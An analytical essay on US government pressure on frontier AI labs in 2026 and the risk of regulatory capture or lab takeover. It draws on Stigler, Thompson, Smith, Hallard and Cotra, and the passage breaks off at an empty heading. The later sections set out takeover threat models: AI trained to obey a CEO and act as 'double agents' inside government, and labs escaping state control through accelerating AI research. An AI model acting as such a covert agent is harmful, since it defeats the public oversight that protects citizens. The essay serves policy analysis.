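# Government pressure on frontier AI companies and the risk of capture by leading labs

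## What capture means and how governments can press AI companies

Frontier AI companies, also called leading labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Governments regulate these companies, buy from them and rely on them for advice. Economists have long warned that an industry in such a position can end up steering the officials who supervise it, which they call regulatory capture. Some people have a larger fear about AI, which is that a single lab could become more powerful than the government overseeing it. Government pressure means using contracts, orders, legal threats or market access to make a company do what it would not otherwise do. People disagree about whether such pressure lowers the risk of capture, and every side can point to events in 2026 that support its view.

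On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the company's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The department reversed itself less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Meanwhile, the industry remained involved in policy. Axios described two Silicon Valley figures, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, as "key architects" of the administration's AI agenda, and Axios' *Inside the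 alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported in July that companies and officials were working together on the framework for vetting new models.

Some observers conclude that the state still has more power than the labs, because one letter from an official took a company's best products off the market. Others doubt this will last, because a lab whose models keep improving could become too powerful for the state to control with the tools it has today. Some also object to discretionary pressure, which officials apply case by case without binding published criteria. Such pressure gives companies a strong reason to please the officials in charge, which may lead to favouritism. People disagree partly because they use "capture" to mean quite different things.

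### Defining capture

The modern theory of capture dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's powers to tax, subsidise, forbid and compel, which any industry would like to have used in its favour.

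Stigler expected industries to seek control over who may enter rather than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share the money. Voters rarely stop them, because each voter loses only a little and cannot vote on every such question separately, while the firms can gain a lot.

Later writers extended the idea in several ways. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the theory and evidence since Stigler and gave two definitions, which the law professor Gregory Dickinson quotes in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). The broad definition is any process by which special interests influence any form of state intervention. The narrow one covers only the process by which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that should control them. Under the broad definition, almost any successful lobbying counts as capture, even when a lab engineer persuades officials to correct a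 mistake in a draft safety test.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Influence alone is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad rule that industry had no part in. Most of the experts interviewed for the paper in early 2024 did not think US AI policy was captured. Stigler had mostly described rules that keep rivals out, but this definition also includes rules too weak to protect the public, exceptions for particular companies, and agencies without the money to enforce anything. A lab could capture policy by winning a licensing scheme that shuts out start-ups, or by blocking one that the public needed.

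Regulatory capture is policy that serves the regulated industry against the public interest because of that industry's influence. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that observers diagnose capture far too easily. They want anyone who alleges it to start with an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn. The accuser must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately in a way that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

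The executive order on advanced AI that Trump issued in June 2026 explicitly barred mandatory government licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Some labs may well gain from that, but a critic calling it capture would first have to explain why licensing would have served the public, and then trace the ban to the companies' own efforts. Trump had delayed an earlier version of the order because, he said, it might threaten America's lead over China. That could be the real reason, or it could be an argument that companies had given to officials. The fact that companies benefit doesn't show which.

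Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would do better with no regulation at all, or with an entirely new policy and agency, and weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is nearly everywhere. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape any law written specifically for them and recommends relying on older general law, such as contract, fraud and liability for harm. That advice is most persuasive if capture is usually strong, because a weakly captured AI regulator could still be worth having and repairing.

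### Captured rules, dependence and takeover

The plainest form of capture is a rule bent in an industry's favour. Stigler gives an example from the early 1930s, when American railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Road damage doesn't justify the difference, because a truck does the same damage whichever stations it serves. Comparing limits across 48 states, Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where longer rail journeys made trucks less of a threat to railways. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so concern for the highways seems to have mattered too. Together these three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

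The technology industry has subtler ways to get the same result. Dickinson argues that dominant firms offer their own internal practices to regulators as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply. An AI safety standard modelled on one lab's own tests could have the same effect as the Texas truck limit, even if everyone involved sincerely cared about safety.

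A state can also come to depend on a supplier without any rule changing, and that dependence gives the supplier bargaining power, even if the supplier never uses it. According to the legal-affairs site Just Security, US military and intelligence agencies had already "extensively deployed" Anthropic's Claude models when Hegseth announced the company's designation. He intended to keep the models in use for up to six months. Just Security took the delay as a sign that he did not really believe in the risk, but it is also what one would expect if the agencies could not easily replace Claude. In April, when appeals judges in Washington declined to pause the designation, they wrote of the Pentagon's need for "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

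In the extreme case, takeover, a lab or its leaders gain power that the state can no longer check. Stigler assumed that this does not happen. In his account, the state has one resource that it does not share "with even the mightiest of its citizens: the power to coerce". A takeover would end that monopoly. Suppose that one company's models ran a country's weapons, payment systems and police networks, and that its chief executive ignored a court order, knowing that nobody could enforce it without the company's help. No AI company is in that position, but one that was would not need the state's permission for anything. A lab that only bends rules still needs a strong state to enforce them on its rivals.

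A government that cannot do without an AI supplier may soften rules for it, and a supplier that governments cannot replace is closer to being beyond their control. Government pressure may reduce one of these problems without affecting the other. If the Pentagon drops a supplier, it depends less on that company, though perhaps more on a competitor, and it does not change rules that other companies have shaped.

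### The instruments of pressure

Governments can press a lab in several ways, which differ a good deal in speed and in the legal authority they require. The examples here are mostly American because the best-known labs are American or belong to American companies.

Contracts are the most ordinary way for a government to press AI companies. It can refuse to buy unless the seller accepts its terms. In January 2026, for example, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court ruling. A government needs only its normal authority to buy things to do this, and it works only on companies that want the business.

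A supply-chain risk designation goes further by letting an agency bar a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts on the finding that the supplier endangers national security. The Pentagon invoked two laws against Anthropic, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It had never before applied the label to an American company, according to the think tank R Street. The finding requires a real security risk, and judges have disagreed about whether there was one. In August, a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one.

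The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put national defence orders ahead of a company's other business and demand information from industry. President Joe Biden used it to make AI companies disclose information about their models, which Republicans and the industry regarded as overreach. Trump scrapped the reporting requirements and, as of July 2026, had not invoked the act himself, according to Axios.

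Export controls limit the supply of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, including foreign nationals inside the United States. Their main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, with no public consultation. The June ban on foreigners shut out everyone in practice, because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The law may not cover the use of a model, because it applies to the "release" of technology, and a person who types a question into a model never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the government's probable reading of the law "a considerable stretch".

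In a pre-release review, the government tests a model before the public can use it. The June executive order provides for a 30-day review window and rules out compulsory licensing, so the review is formally voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says that after the export controls the arrangement is "voluntary" in name only. A company that has watched a competitor lose its two best models for weeks may not feel free to decline. Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set the standards and the process if Washington means to switch models on and off.

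Legislation with penalties is the slowest route. A legislature sets duties in advance and attaches fines or criminal punishment to breaches, and courts can then hold both companies and officials to the text. In 2025, for instance, New Jersey created criminal penalties for making or spreading certain deepfakes, in one of many state laws that Dickinson lists. The European Union's AI Act allows fines tied to a company's worldwide turnover. The US Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law by July 2026. This helps explain why the administration used tools designed for procurement and foreign trade, which are quick because they leave so much to the judgement of a few officials.

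### Power and independence

A government that can force a lab to comply may still be badly placed to decide when to do so. The power to coerce depends on legal authority and on having something the company needs. Regulatory independence is a regulator's ability to decide without direction from the industry or from elected officials. An agency can be independent of one but not the other. For example, a regulator that no company can sway may still do whatever the president's staff ask.

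The events of 2026 raise doubts on both counts. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the June export order began with concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Its warning about a flaw in the model's safeguards may have been sound, and passing on a sound warning is not capture, but officials need some way to check such warnings. Axios reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, had an operating budget of $15 million in July, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought it needed $84 million a year for the tasks in Trump's AI plan. Without expert staff, officials must rely on companies with a stake in the outcome for much of their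 information.

On independence from politicians, the two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had used its ample power on the basis of an honest judgement about risk. The California judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might alter Claude to stop it performing certain military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

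Older American agencies illustrate how power and independence from industry can come apart.

| | More independent of industry | Less independent of industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong power** | The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market. Carpenter and Moss report that capture there is "far from complete". | The Civil Aeronautics Board could refuse entry to new airlines. Stigler noted in 1971 that it had not allowed one new trunk line since its creation in 1938. |
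| **Weak power** | The Government Accountability Office investigates federal programmes for Congress and publishes what it finds, but it can only recommend changes. | The Interstate Commerce Commission supervised railways in the 1890s. A railway lawyer described that supervision as "almost entirely nominal". |

The entries in the right-hand column are less certain than they look. The lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railway president in 1892 to use the commission rather than seek its abolition. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only one interested party's prediction of how the commission would behave. They regard the aeronautics board as perhaps the closest to a fully demonstrated case in American history, but they question how well anyone has shown that the airlines caused the policy.

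The Government Accountability Office is independent, but it lacks the power to make agencies act on its findings. In April 2025, for example, it reported "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" (cited in Dickinson), but it cannot make any agency hire more.

Legislators can give a regulator power in a single vote, and officials can sometimes find it in an old statute. Independence takes longer to build because it requires expert staff, steady funding and some protection for people who reach unwelcome conclusions. A government in a hurry to control AI companies will therefore tend to get the power first. This is risky because Stigler's argument about why industries want regulation implies that companies have more reason to capture a regulator that has power. The aeronautics board, for example, was useful to established airlines mainly because it could keep competitors out.

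## The case that the state keeps the upper hand

Because governments have armies, police and prisons and AI companies do not, some writers conclude that a lab can defy a government only as long as the government tolerates it, however good the lab's models become. The technology analyst Ben Thompson made the best-known version of this argument in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published on Stratechery in March 2026, days after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Thompson thought its leaders had failed to take their own predictions about AI seriously.

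### Thompson's argument from force

Thompson begins with international law. The United States had just attacked Iran, and commentators were arguing over which side had broken the law. He considers that debate pointless because nobody can enforce international law against a powerful state. In an interview on the technology talk show TBPN, he applied the same reasoning to domestic law, saying that people pay their taxes because someone with a gun will eventually come to the house of anyone who doesn't.

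He then turns to weapons. The United States can bomb Iran, but it cannot do the same to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself compared selling advanced AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and Thompson takes the comparison literally. Set out in order, his argument runs:

1. Laws and rights hold only while someone with enough force stands behind them.
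2. A few capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, are powerful enough to limit what even a strong state can do.
3. AI is on its way to becoming one of them, as Amodei expects.
4. A state will not tolerate an independent private organisation that controls such a capability.
5. An AI company must therefore accept a subordinate position, or the state will destroy it or remove its leader.

The claim about where AI is heading is a forecast, and Thompson says current models are "obviously not yet so powerful that they rival the U.S. military". His argument gives a state a reason to move against a lab at some point, but it explains the dispute of early 2026 only if officials were looking well ahead.

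Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has long called for more public oversight of AI, doubts that the government had come to see AI companies as builders of private nuclear weapons. If it had, Wiblin (2026) argues, it would have worried about the whole industry and asked Congress for new powers. Instead, it punished one company and signed a contract with that company's main rival. Wiblin also complains that Thompson moves from predicting what powerful people will do to telling everyone else to accept it. Thompson told TBPN that he had meant only to describe, and wished he had said so in the essay. By "intolerable", he said, he had meant intolerable to those with power. The essay does end by telling Anthropic to adapt, so the complaint has some basis, but Thompson's prediction could be right even if his advice is bad.

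### Smith on the monopoly of force, and Luckey on democracy

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the blogger Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of a state. He argues that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force, because it could not make laws or protect anyone if a private militia could defeat it. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. Someone with a single nuclear bomb could not defeat the US military, but could destroy a city before the military could prevent it. Many people in the AI industry expect their technology to become at least that powerful, so Smith regards a lab's demand to keep full control of it as a demand for private nuclear weapons.

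Smith then imagines a lab that builds an AI far beyond human ability and keeps it obedient. The lab's head would be "Emperor of Earth". If several labs succeeded, a few warlords would rule, with governments beneath them. Smith thinks it unreasonable to expect any state, democratic or not, to let that happen. He is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes Hegseth's methods, but he thinks the labs can only submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

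A company can work with the state without ruling it or belonging to it, as private makers of fighter jets and missiles do. Smith could call that submission, but then the word would cover everything from an export licence to outright seizure, and most of the disagreement is about where in that range AI companies should end up.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, is more concerned with who has the right to decide. A ban on autonomous weapons is harder to apply than it looks. Luckey asks what counts as autonomous, and whether protecting a ship during an attack counts as defence. Whoever answers such questions is making military policy, and he wants that to be someone voters can remove. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), he said that people who think defence companies should go beyond what the law requires in choosing their customers want a "corporatocracy".

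Wiblin accepts that this could be a good reason for the Pentagon to end a contract and find an easier supplier, but he denies that it justifies punishing the company. He argues that people can believe in elected control of the army without being obliged to work for it on any terms it likes. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans who backed AI companies' limits on what the armed forces do with their products outnumbered those who wanted the military to have a free hand by almost two to one. Luckey could reply that a democracy governs by elections and laws, not polls, but that reply would be stronger if a law had settled the question. The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) pointed out that Congress was missing from the whole affair and had not even approved the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War. Thompson answers that Congress should then pass a law on surveillance,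 and that people who would rather leave the matter to Amodei are giving up on democracy.

These arguments rest on different assumptions. Luckey's depends on the United States being a democracy, whereas Thompson and Smith would expect a dictator to act much as a president would. If AI stopped improving, Thompson and Smith would have little reason to expect a showdown, but Luckey would still want elected officials to decide how soldiers use it. Thompson predicts what people with power will do. Smith describes what a state must do to remain a state, but states sometimes fail to do this, so Smith's reasoning alone does not show that the state will win.

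### What the leverage consists of

A frontier lab depends on companies that have their own reasons to keep the government happy. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which have Pentagon contracts, and Thompson assumes the chip maker Nvidia does too. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that could have ruined the lab. But the law covers only work done under government contracts, so Amazon could still host Claude as long as it kept Claude out of the services it sold to the government.

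Officials have other ways to reach both the labs and their suppliers. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel lists several. The federal government controls permits for the power plants that new data centres need, and it enforces antitrust law. It could also make its contracts with large technology companies depend, perhaps without saying so, on their dropping a particular lab. Data centres, which consist of land, buildings, turbines and grid connections, are especially exposed because companies cannot move them abroad and police can enter them. Models are harder to control. Thompson points out that governments can track and intercept nuclear material far more easily than software.

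The government can also put pressure on labs through their staff. Many researchers at American labs are foreigners on work visas, which the government can renew quickly, slowly or not at all. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work), suggests that officials might not need to use formal powers. A few officials could visit each lab, ask politely to follow its progress and mention how unpleasant it would be if Congress got involved. The essay argues that existing laws on military technology are so broad that labs would be foolish to resist in court. But it relies partly on chatbots for that legal opinion, and Anthropic has since sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases.

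Courts and police enforce all these powers, but judges can also rule against officials. A lab that wins in court is still subject to the state, because it has relied on one part of the state to restrain another.

The state would find it hard to do without the labs, though. Thompson told TBPN that government AI contracts are worth single-digit billions of dollars, while the industry's spending on data centres and equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year. Only a company that sells to everyone can recover such costs. He compared this with Intel's early days, when co-founder Bob Noyce sold chips to the government but refused to design them for it because the civilian market was so much larger. Unlike nuclear weapons, which began as a government programme, AI is sold to many customers, of which the government is one. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*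 (2026) reports that in mid-March the Pentagon was still using Claude on Anthropic's terms and was offering senior leaders extensions beyond the six-month phase-out.

Patel thinks the Pentagon's leverage over its suppliers could reverse. Amazon and Google can now keep Claude out of their Pentagon work fairly easily. If AI comes to help build and run every product, that separation may become impossible, and a company that had to choose between Claude and the Pentagon might drop the Pentagon, which provides only a tiny share of its revenue. He may be underestimating the government's other powers. A cloud company that gave up its military contracts would still need power permits and face the antitrust authorities, so the government could still put pressure on it.

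### Control by degrees

Talk of the state taking over the labs became common in March. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warned that technology companies would bring about nationalisation if they both took white-collar jobs and defied the armed forces, Fortune (2026) reported. In 2024, AI governance researchers had predicted "soft nationalisation", in which the government would leave the companies in private hands but gradually take control of them as security worries grew. It might begin with reports on large training runs and officials stationed inside the labs, go on to security clearances for staff and approval of customers, and eventually take seats on company boards. The researchers saw full ownership as a last resort. They thought Washington was unlikely to seize the labs in a new Manhattan Project, because private investors had put more than $1 trillion into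 the industry and the country could lose its technical lead.

Events have partly borne this out. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes an escalation in which the government first learns what labs are doing, then sets conditions on what they release, and then draws them into classified work. Biden's 2023 reporting rules gave the government more information about the labs. The 30-day review in Trump's June order and the export restrictions on Fable 5 moved towards conditions on release. Trump also expressed interest in taking public stakes in leading labs, and his administration had already taken one in the chip maker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI that surpasses humans. The article concludes that the United States is not close to formal nationalisation but that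 soft nationalisation has begun.

The 2024 forecast was right that control would grow without seizure, but this was a fairly safe prediction, because its list of measures ran from ordinary contracts to a full buyout and so covered almost anything a government might do. Banks and drug makers are closely supervised, and few people would call them softly nationalised. Control has not grown steadily either, since Trump scrapped Biden's reporting rules before his own administration found other ways to intervene. The forecast described officials choosing sets of measures to suit each threat, but in the Cairo Review's account of the Fable 5 episode, cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised a decision together. The account suggests that cloud companies may become regulators of a sort, because Amazon both hosts Anthropic's models and raised the alarm about one of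 them.

This kind of control has mixed effects on the risk of capture. The Cairo Review predicts that labs will end up much like defence contractors, privately owned but bound to the state by classified work, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. A company in that position would struggle to take over the government, though officials who needed its products might still treat it leniently. In Hallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), a former technical employee of a frontier lab notes that the Pentagon often picks contractors for reasons other than quality, such as where their factories create jobs or which members of Congress support them. Labs that depended on government favour could start competing to please officials.

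### Is AI enough like a bomb?

Patel partly agrees with Thompson. He says that in Hegseth's place he would probably also have refused Anthropic's terms, because no army can let a contractor shut off technology the army relies on. But he objects to threatening the company's whole business, and to the comparison with nuclear weapons that makes the threat look reasonable.

Patel argues that AI resembles industrialisation, which changed the whole economy, rather than a bomb, which does one thing. The industrial revolution also produced terrible weapons, including chemical weapons and bombers, but free societies restricted particular weapons and uses instead of giving governments control of every factory. Patel would likewise ban particular uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and he would add laws against government surveillance. He also points out that several companies can build frontier models.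 A government that dislikes one lab's terms can sign with another, so it has little need to break the first.

Smith's warlords are only a partial answer to this. Competition between labs keeps any one of them from dominating the others, but it does not guarantee that the government stays stronger than all of them. Patel expects the technology to spread well beyond the leading labs, with freely available models matching the frontier about a year later. That would make warlords of any kind less likely. But he concedes that private control would be unacceptable if one company gained an insurmountable lead and might use it to take over the world. He and Thompson therefore disagree more about how likely that situation is than about what a state should do in it.

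### Motive, timing and competence

Even if Thompson is right about motives, a state can want to stop something and fail. North Korea is an awkward example for him because the United States badly wanted to keep it from getting nuclear weapons and failed. Washington then had to live with an outcome it had called unacceptable. If a powerful lab is like a nuclear state, the government must act before the lab becomes that powerful, when the danger is still open to doubt.

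Governments have a mixed record of controlling other technologies. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* credits them with greatly slowing the spread of nuclear weapons and moderately slowing that of missiles, but they failed to control cryptography. Like nuclear weapons, frontier models take enormous facilities to build, and the data centres are hard to hide. Once trained, though, a model is a file that anyone can copy, like encryption software. The essay predicts that national security officials will grasp the importance of AI before politicians do, but leaves open whether they will act in time. A lab could hide its progress for a while, but its best chance of escaping control would be an advance too fast for officials to follow.

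Thompson's argument also treats the state as a single actor, but in 2026 it often didn't act as one. Three months after the Pentagon's designation, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to reports cited by The Cairo Review. A divided government can still do a company serious harm, but a lab that has lost one official's support may find another official who needs its product.

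The most practical objection is that a government could defeat a lab and still lose much of the lab's value. Hallard argues that much of this value is the staff's unwritten knowledge of which experiments to try and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong. Meta hired leading researchers from its competitors with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still did not regain a place among the top American labs. Many of the most important researchers are already rich and chose their employer partly for its mission. Californian employers generally cannot stop staff from leaving for a rival.

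Hallard imagines how coercion might go. The government forces a lab to hand over its current model, which falls behind the competition within months. The government then demands the newest model and finds that it has learned in training to refuse some military tasks. After a legal fight the lab agrees to remove the refusals, but the work takes twice as long as usual and several senior safety researchers resign. Investors become alarmed, and the government rescues the company in return for board seats. New clearance and reporting requirements slow the lab further, and the government ends up in control of a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

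Each of the state's main levers has a cost in this account:

| Lever | What the state could do | What it might break, according to Hallard |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | Give a more willing lab the chips, power or data centres | New chip orders take months or years, and the other lab must be able to use what it gets |
| Digital capital | Transfer data, training methods or model weights | The most valuable knowledge is often unwritten |
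| Money | Offer subsidies, loan guarantees or protection from lawsuits | Audits and secrecy rules slow research, and cash is rarely the main shortage |
| Governance | Take board seats and replace the chief executive | Researchers can leave, or stop trying so hard |
| Talent | Use visas and clearances to steer staff to favoured labs | Foreign researchers may lose confidence in the whole industry |
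| Regulation | Burden a disobedient lab with permits, tariffs and environmental rules | The target slows down, but no other lab gets better |

The events of 2026 have not really tested this thought experiment. In June, months after the designation, Anthropic was still producing models strong enough to alarm officials, but nobody had yet forced its researchers to build something they objected to. China may offer a hint. Beijing can compel its companies far more easily than Washington can, but the Cairo Review argues that the Chinese government has good reason to steer its labs rather than seize them, because a lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with plenty of state computing power.

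Thompson could reply more harshly that a state that fears a rival power does not need the lab to work afterwards. Destruction is one of the outcomes he describes, and resignations would only speed it up. But the United States would also be destroying part of its own lead over Chinese labs, which Hallard puts at about seven months in early 2026. The threat is therefore more believable against one lab among several than against the only lab at the frontier.

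Hallard's own counterargument is that the staff may not matter for much longer, because labs are trying to automate as much of their research as they can. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may collapse under government pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research would be more like an ordinary defence contractor. Governments can replace executives, sue them or threaten them with prison. On this view, the state may do best to wait. But automation could also speed up the lab's progress, and it would leave fewer employees to resign or raise the alarm if the executives decided to stop obeying the government.

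## The case that a leading lab could outgrow the state

A state can coerce a lab today partly because the state's police and soldiers can do their jobs without that lab. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, thinks this might not last. She describes how one company could become more powerful than nations, and much of her argument holds even if nobody at the company intends this.

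### Cotra's argument

Cotra begins by observing that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. In the same way, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Models can already find so many flaws in important software that developers need their own models to fix them in time. Auditors may eventually need AI to spot fraud by AI, and police may need drones to counter intelligent drones.

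This alone gives no company power over the state, because a government could buy its AI from several. But Cotra also expects AI to speed up AI research enormously. The top labs have been within a few months of one another for a couple of years, and their chatbots are fairly interchangeable. Once AI does most of the research, a lab a few months ahead might have far more capable AI than anyone else. Rival models would be too weak to defend against it, so police and armed forces that needed protection from the company would have to rely on the company's own AI.

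If that company had trained its models to obey its chief executive rather than the chain of command, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. Alternatively, the company might keep its best model to itself and use it to design weapons that could threaten the US military.

The first step of this argument already has a real example, though nothing like the later steps has happened. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software first. That was probably sensible, but a private company decided who could defend themselves and when.

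A defender may also manage with a weaker model than the attacker's. A bank can inspect its own source code, for example, and the police can enter a data centre and switch it off. It is unclear how much weaker the defender's model can safely be, so most of the argument depends on how large a gap in capability a few months' lead can produce.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose two labs follow the same path, with one three months behind the other. If AI makes research ten times faster, that three-month lag amounts to thirty months of progress at the old pace, about the time from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to September 2025.

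The gap is the lead multiplied by the speed-up. In months of progress at the old pace, it comes to:

| Lead on the calendar | Research 1.3 times faster | 2 times faster | 3 times faster | 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 months | 3.9 | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| 6 months | 7.8 | 12 | 18 | 60 |

If research runs twice as fast as usual, a three-month lead equals six months of ordinary progress, which hardly seems enough to overpower a country. But even a one-month lead equals ten months of ordinary progress if research runs ten times as fast.

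The table assumes that both labs speed up equally and that the new pace is steady. If the follower cannot speed up at all, perhaps because its models are not quite good enough to do research, the gap grows every month. Even if the leader works only twice as fast as before, a three-month gap becomes fifteen months after a year.

The gap also grows if the acceleration compounds. Suppose research now runs at twice the old pace and the pace doubles every six months. A rival that stays three months behind would be missing about five months of progress at the old pace today. In a year, it would be missing about twenty months.

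The gap would also narrow because researchers change jobs, rivals learn from products once they are on sale, and later discoveries may be harder to make. Months of progress also do not bring a proportional gain in power, because a model that is far ahead in mathematics may be only slightly better at running a factory or an army.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence on the speed-up is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR staff wrote after eleven weeks inside the company. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true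 figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

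Progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

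Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This number is less useful because research involves much besides code. If everything else took half a researcher's time and could not go any faster, even instant coding would only double their output. In a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, one commenter suggested that programmers can now test many more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. That would produce a lot more code without a matching rise in progress.

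Google DeepMind's evidence is harder to interpret. Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. On November 29 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing AI that helps people build its successor, though the phrase can also mean AI that builds its successor without people. AI now helps the lab's staff design models, produce training data and find bugs, as Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*.

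Both statements could be true, because AI might improve a model, for instance by producing better training data, without speeding up its overall development. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks, but frequent releases don't prove fast research, because a company can choose when to ship what it has. The settings may also have influenced the statements, since a safety report that found rapid acceleration would have raised awkward questions for Google, whereas Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview after a run of product launches. Neither statement includes a number that could go in the table.

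At a workshop in July 2025, some experts took the prospect of dramatic acceleration seriously, while others saw AI as one more software tool, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. METR's findings make the second view harder to hold. They surprised some specialists, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

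A doubling is still far short of the tenfold speed-up in the worked example. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. METR's figures show that Anthropic has sped up, but a short period of faster progress cannot establish that the speed will keep rising.

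### What outsiders can see

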